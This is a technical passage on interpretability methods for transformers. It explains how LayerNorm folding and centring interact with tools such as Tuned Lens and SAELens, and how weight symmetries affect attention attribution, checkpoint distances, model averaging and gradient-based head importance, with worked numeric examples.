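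Processing a model's weights can conflict with a tool fitted to that model. The tutorial for Tuned Lens, a trained version of the logit lens, loads GPT-2 through TransformerLens with `fold_ln=False` because the tuned lens applies the final LayerNorm itself. If the lens applied the original gain γ and the output matrix already contained it, the gain would count twice, and a coordinate with a gain of 3 would be multiplied by 9.

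*Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to the SAELens library, says that it is often best to set `center_writing_weights` to False when loading the model, but gives no reason. Keeping the raw stream would at least avoid a mismatch when someone applies the autoencoder to activations from the original weights. The SAELens documentation also says that its autoencoders accept any activation tensor of the right size. Centred and raw activations have the same size, so the software cannot detect a mismatch from the shape.

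A change in TransformerLens's defaults makes such mismatches more likely. Older versions processed the weights on loading, but the new loading method in version 3.0 leaves them raw unless the user asks for processing (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*). An autoencoder trained under the old defaults can therefore receive raw activations after an upgrade to the new method. According to the migration guide, calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` restores the old processing. The call overwrites the weights and discards their means, so the user must reload the model to recover the raw weights.

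### Attributing attention scores

Analysts can also split attention scores into contributions from features of the keys. If σ stays fixed at each position, these contributions add up to the score. But adding the same amount to all of a query's scores doesn't change the softmax output, so a contribution affects the attention weights only through its deviations from its mean over the keys the query can attend to.

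In the following constructed example, three features add up to the scores (2, 1, 0), which give attention weights of (0.665, 0.245, 0.090).

| Feature | Contribution to the scores | After subtracting the mean | Attention weights without the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 5, 5) | (0, 0, 0) | (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) |
| B | (−1, −2, −4) | (1.33, 0.33, −1.67) | (0.212, 0.212, 0.576) |
| C | (−2, −2, −1) | (−0.33, −0.33, 0.67) | (0.705, 0.260, 0.035) |

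The raw contributions are misleading for both features. Feature A contributes the most to the first score, but removing it doesn't change the attention weights. Feature B lowers all three scores, but it is the reason the query attends mostly to the first key.

Features like A may be common. Zhang and colleagues found a large vector in all the keys of some image and video models, and an attribution without centring would give much of the credit to that vector.

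The mean to subtract from the attention scores differs between queries, and in a language model a later query also sees more keys. A table of scores between all possible pairs of tokens, computed directly from the weights, likewise needs a separate mean for each query token's row. Only the differences between entries in a row affect attention, so the size of a single entry doesn't show how strongly the head connects two tokens.

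With rotary positions, a feature that is equally active at every key generally contributes different amounts to the attention scores at different distances. Subtracting the mean across keys preserves these differences, which affect the attention weights. In heads with an extra term in the softmax denominator, the mean also affects the weights, so an analyst should report it separately. In sigmoid attention, the analyst should not subtract the mean.

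### Distances between checkpoints

Researchers compare checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, by the distance between their parameters. This distance includes movement along flat directions. In the earlier three-class layer, adding (10, 10) to every row moves the weights by √(3 × 200) ≈ 24.5 without changing any probability. Centring both versions reduces the distance between them to zero.

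At random initialization, the flat directions account for only 1/n of the squared length of a softmax layer's weights on average, where n is the number of classes. Drift under Adam can make that share much larger. If the mean row of a separate output matrix grew to 0.82 times the average row length, as the mean embedding did in one of Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's models, the flat directions could account for up to 67 percent of the matrix's squared length. Most of the matrix's distance from its initial value could then come from movement that doesn't affect predictions.

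Centring removes shifts along fixed directions, while pairs such as the value and output biases require folding. But folding γ into the reading weights also rescales other changes to those weights. If γ is 6 for some coordinate, a change of 0.1 in an original reading weight becomes a change of 0.6 in the folded one. Distances between processed weights therefore differ from distances between the original weights, and they still depend on a choice of coordinates.

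Even after all four steps, two checkpoints that compute the same function can have weights that are far apart, because symmetries that rescale, mix or reorder weights remain. A large distance between weights is therefore weak evidence that two checkpoints behave differently. Comparing their predictions on the same inputs avoids this problem.

### Averaging two models

Some methods merge two models by averaging their parameters. Shifting one model by αu along a fixed flat direction u shifts the average by ½αu, which does not change the function the merged model computes.

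This argument fails for value and output biases because how they compensate for each other depends on the output matrix W_O. Suppose two one-dimensional attention layers both add a constant of 10 to the stream but have different output weights.

| | W_O | b_V | b_O | Constant W_O·b_V + b_O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Model 1, equivalent version | 3 | 4 | −2 | 10 |
| Model 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
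| Average of models 1 and 2 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Average of the equivalent version and model 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The two versions of model 1 compute the same function, but their averages with model 2 do not. In general, the constant of the averaged model is the average of the two constants minus

¼(W_O − W_O′)(b_V − b_V′),

where the primes mark the second model. In the example this is ¼ × 2 × 4 = 2. The error is zero if the two models share either the output weights or the value biases. Between nearby checkpoints of one training run it is usually small, because it is a product of two small differences.

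Folding the value biases into b_O before averaging makes both b_V zero, so the error disappears. The same applies to β and the biases of the layers that read it. Folding γ first also changes the average. If two models have gains of 1 and 3 and reading weights of 3 and 1, each has a product of 3, so averaging after folding gives 3, while averaging the gains and weights separately gives 2 × 2 = 4. Folding makes the result independent of how each model divides its constants and gains between parameters, but it doesn't guarantee a good merged model, because averaging still combines weights from two different networks.

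### Gradients as a measure of importance

Equivalent models can have very different gradients, which affects the many methods that treat a part of a network as important if the loss has a large gradient in its weights. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, tested this by multiplying a head's query weights and biases by a number c and dividing those of its keys by c. This leaves the attention scores unchanged but divides the query gradients by c and multiplies the key gradients by c. Value and output weights can be rescaled in a similar way.

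In 66 tests on language classifiers, Kim ranked the heads within a layer by gradient size before and after such rescalings. In the median test, only one of the top three heads was the same. Private training methods also use gradient sizes, to shrink the influence of any example whose gradient exceeds a threshold. The rescaling changed whether an example exceeded the threshold for a median of 20.8 percent of examples.

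The effect on pruning can be severe. Kim removed the 15 percent of heads with the smallest gradients from two equivalent versions of an ELECTRA language model trained on the two-class task SST-2. Each version lost 22 heads, four of which differed between the versions. After pruning, one version was 50.9 percent accurate and the other 94.8 percent, the largest gap in 14 such tests. Kim also proves that suitable scales can produce any ranking of the heads, as long as the gradients are not zero.

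Naturally trained models were fairly well balanced. Eight public models required scales of only 0.84 to 1.08 to give the paired weights equal norms. But even mild rescalings led to a gap of 17.9 points in one of Kim's pruning tests.

Kim's examples are rescalings and changes of basis, not shifts. Shifting the parameters along a fixed flat direction leaves every gradient the same, so it doesn't change a ranking by gradient size. Folding the value biases into the output bias can change the ranking, because it changes the gradient of W_O.

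Scores that multiply weights by their gradients are less robust to shifts. In the three-class layer, the first column of weights is (0, 1, 2) and its gradients are (0.665, −0.755, 0.090) when class 2 is correct. The products are (0, −0.755, 0.180), so the weight of class 1 seems irrelevant. Adding 10 to the whole column gives an equivalent model, but the products become (6.65, −8.31, 1.08) and class 1 ranks above class 3.

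Two of Kim's remedies depend on the length of the weights. One scores each block of parameters by the length of its weights times the length of its gradient, and the other rescales paired weights to equal lengths before measuring gradients. Both gave the same top three heads before and after rescaling in all 66 tests, but a free shift can also change the length of the weights. In a LayerNorm model, these scores are therefore well defined only after centring.

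Kim's third remedy, removing a head and measuring the effect on the output, also gave stable rankings under rescaling. However, setting a head's output to zero can give different importance scores in equivalent models, because it also deletes the constant from the head's value bias unless the analyst has already folded that constant into b_O. Replacing the head's output with its average over a dataset gives the same score in each model, because the average includes the constant if the head still has it.
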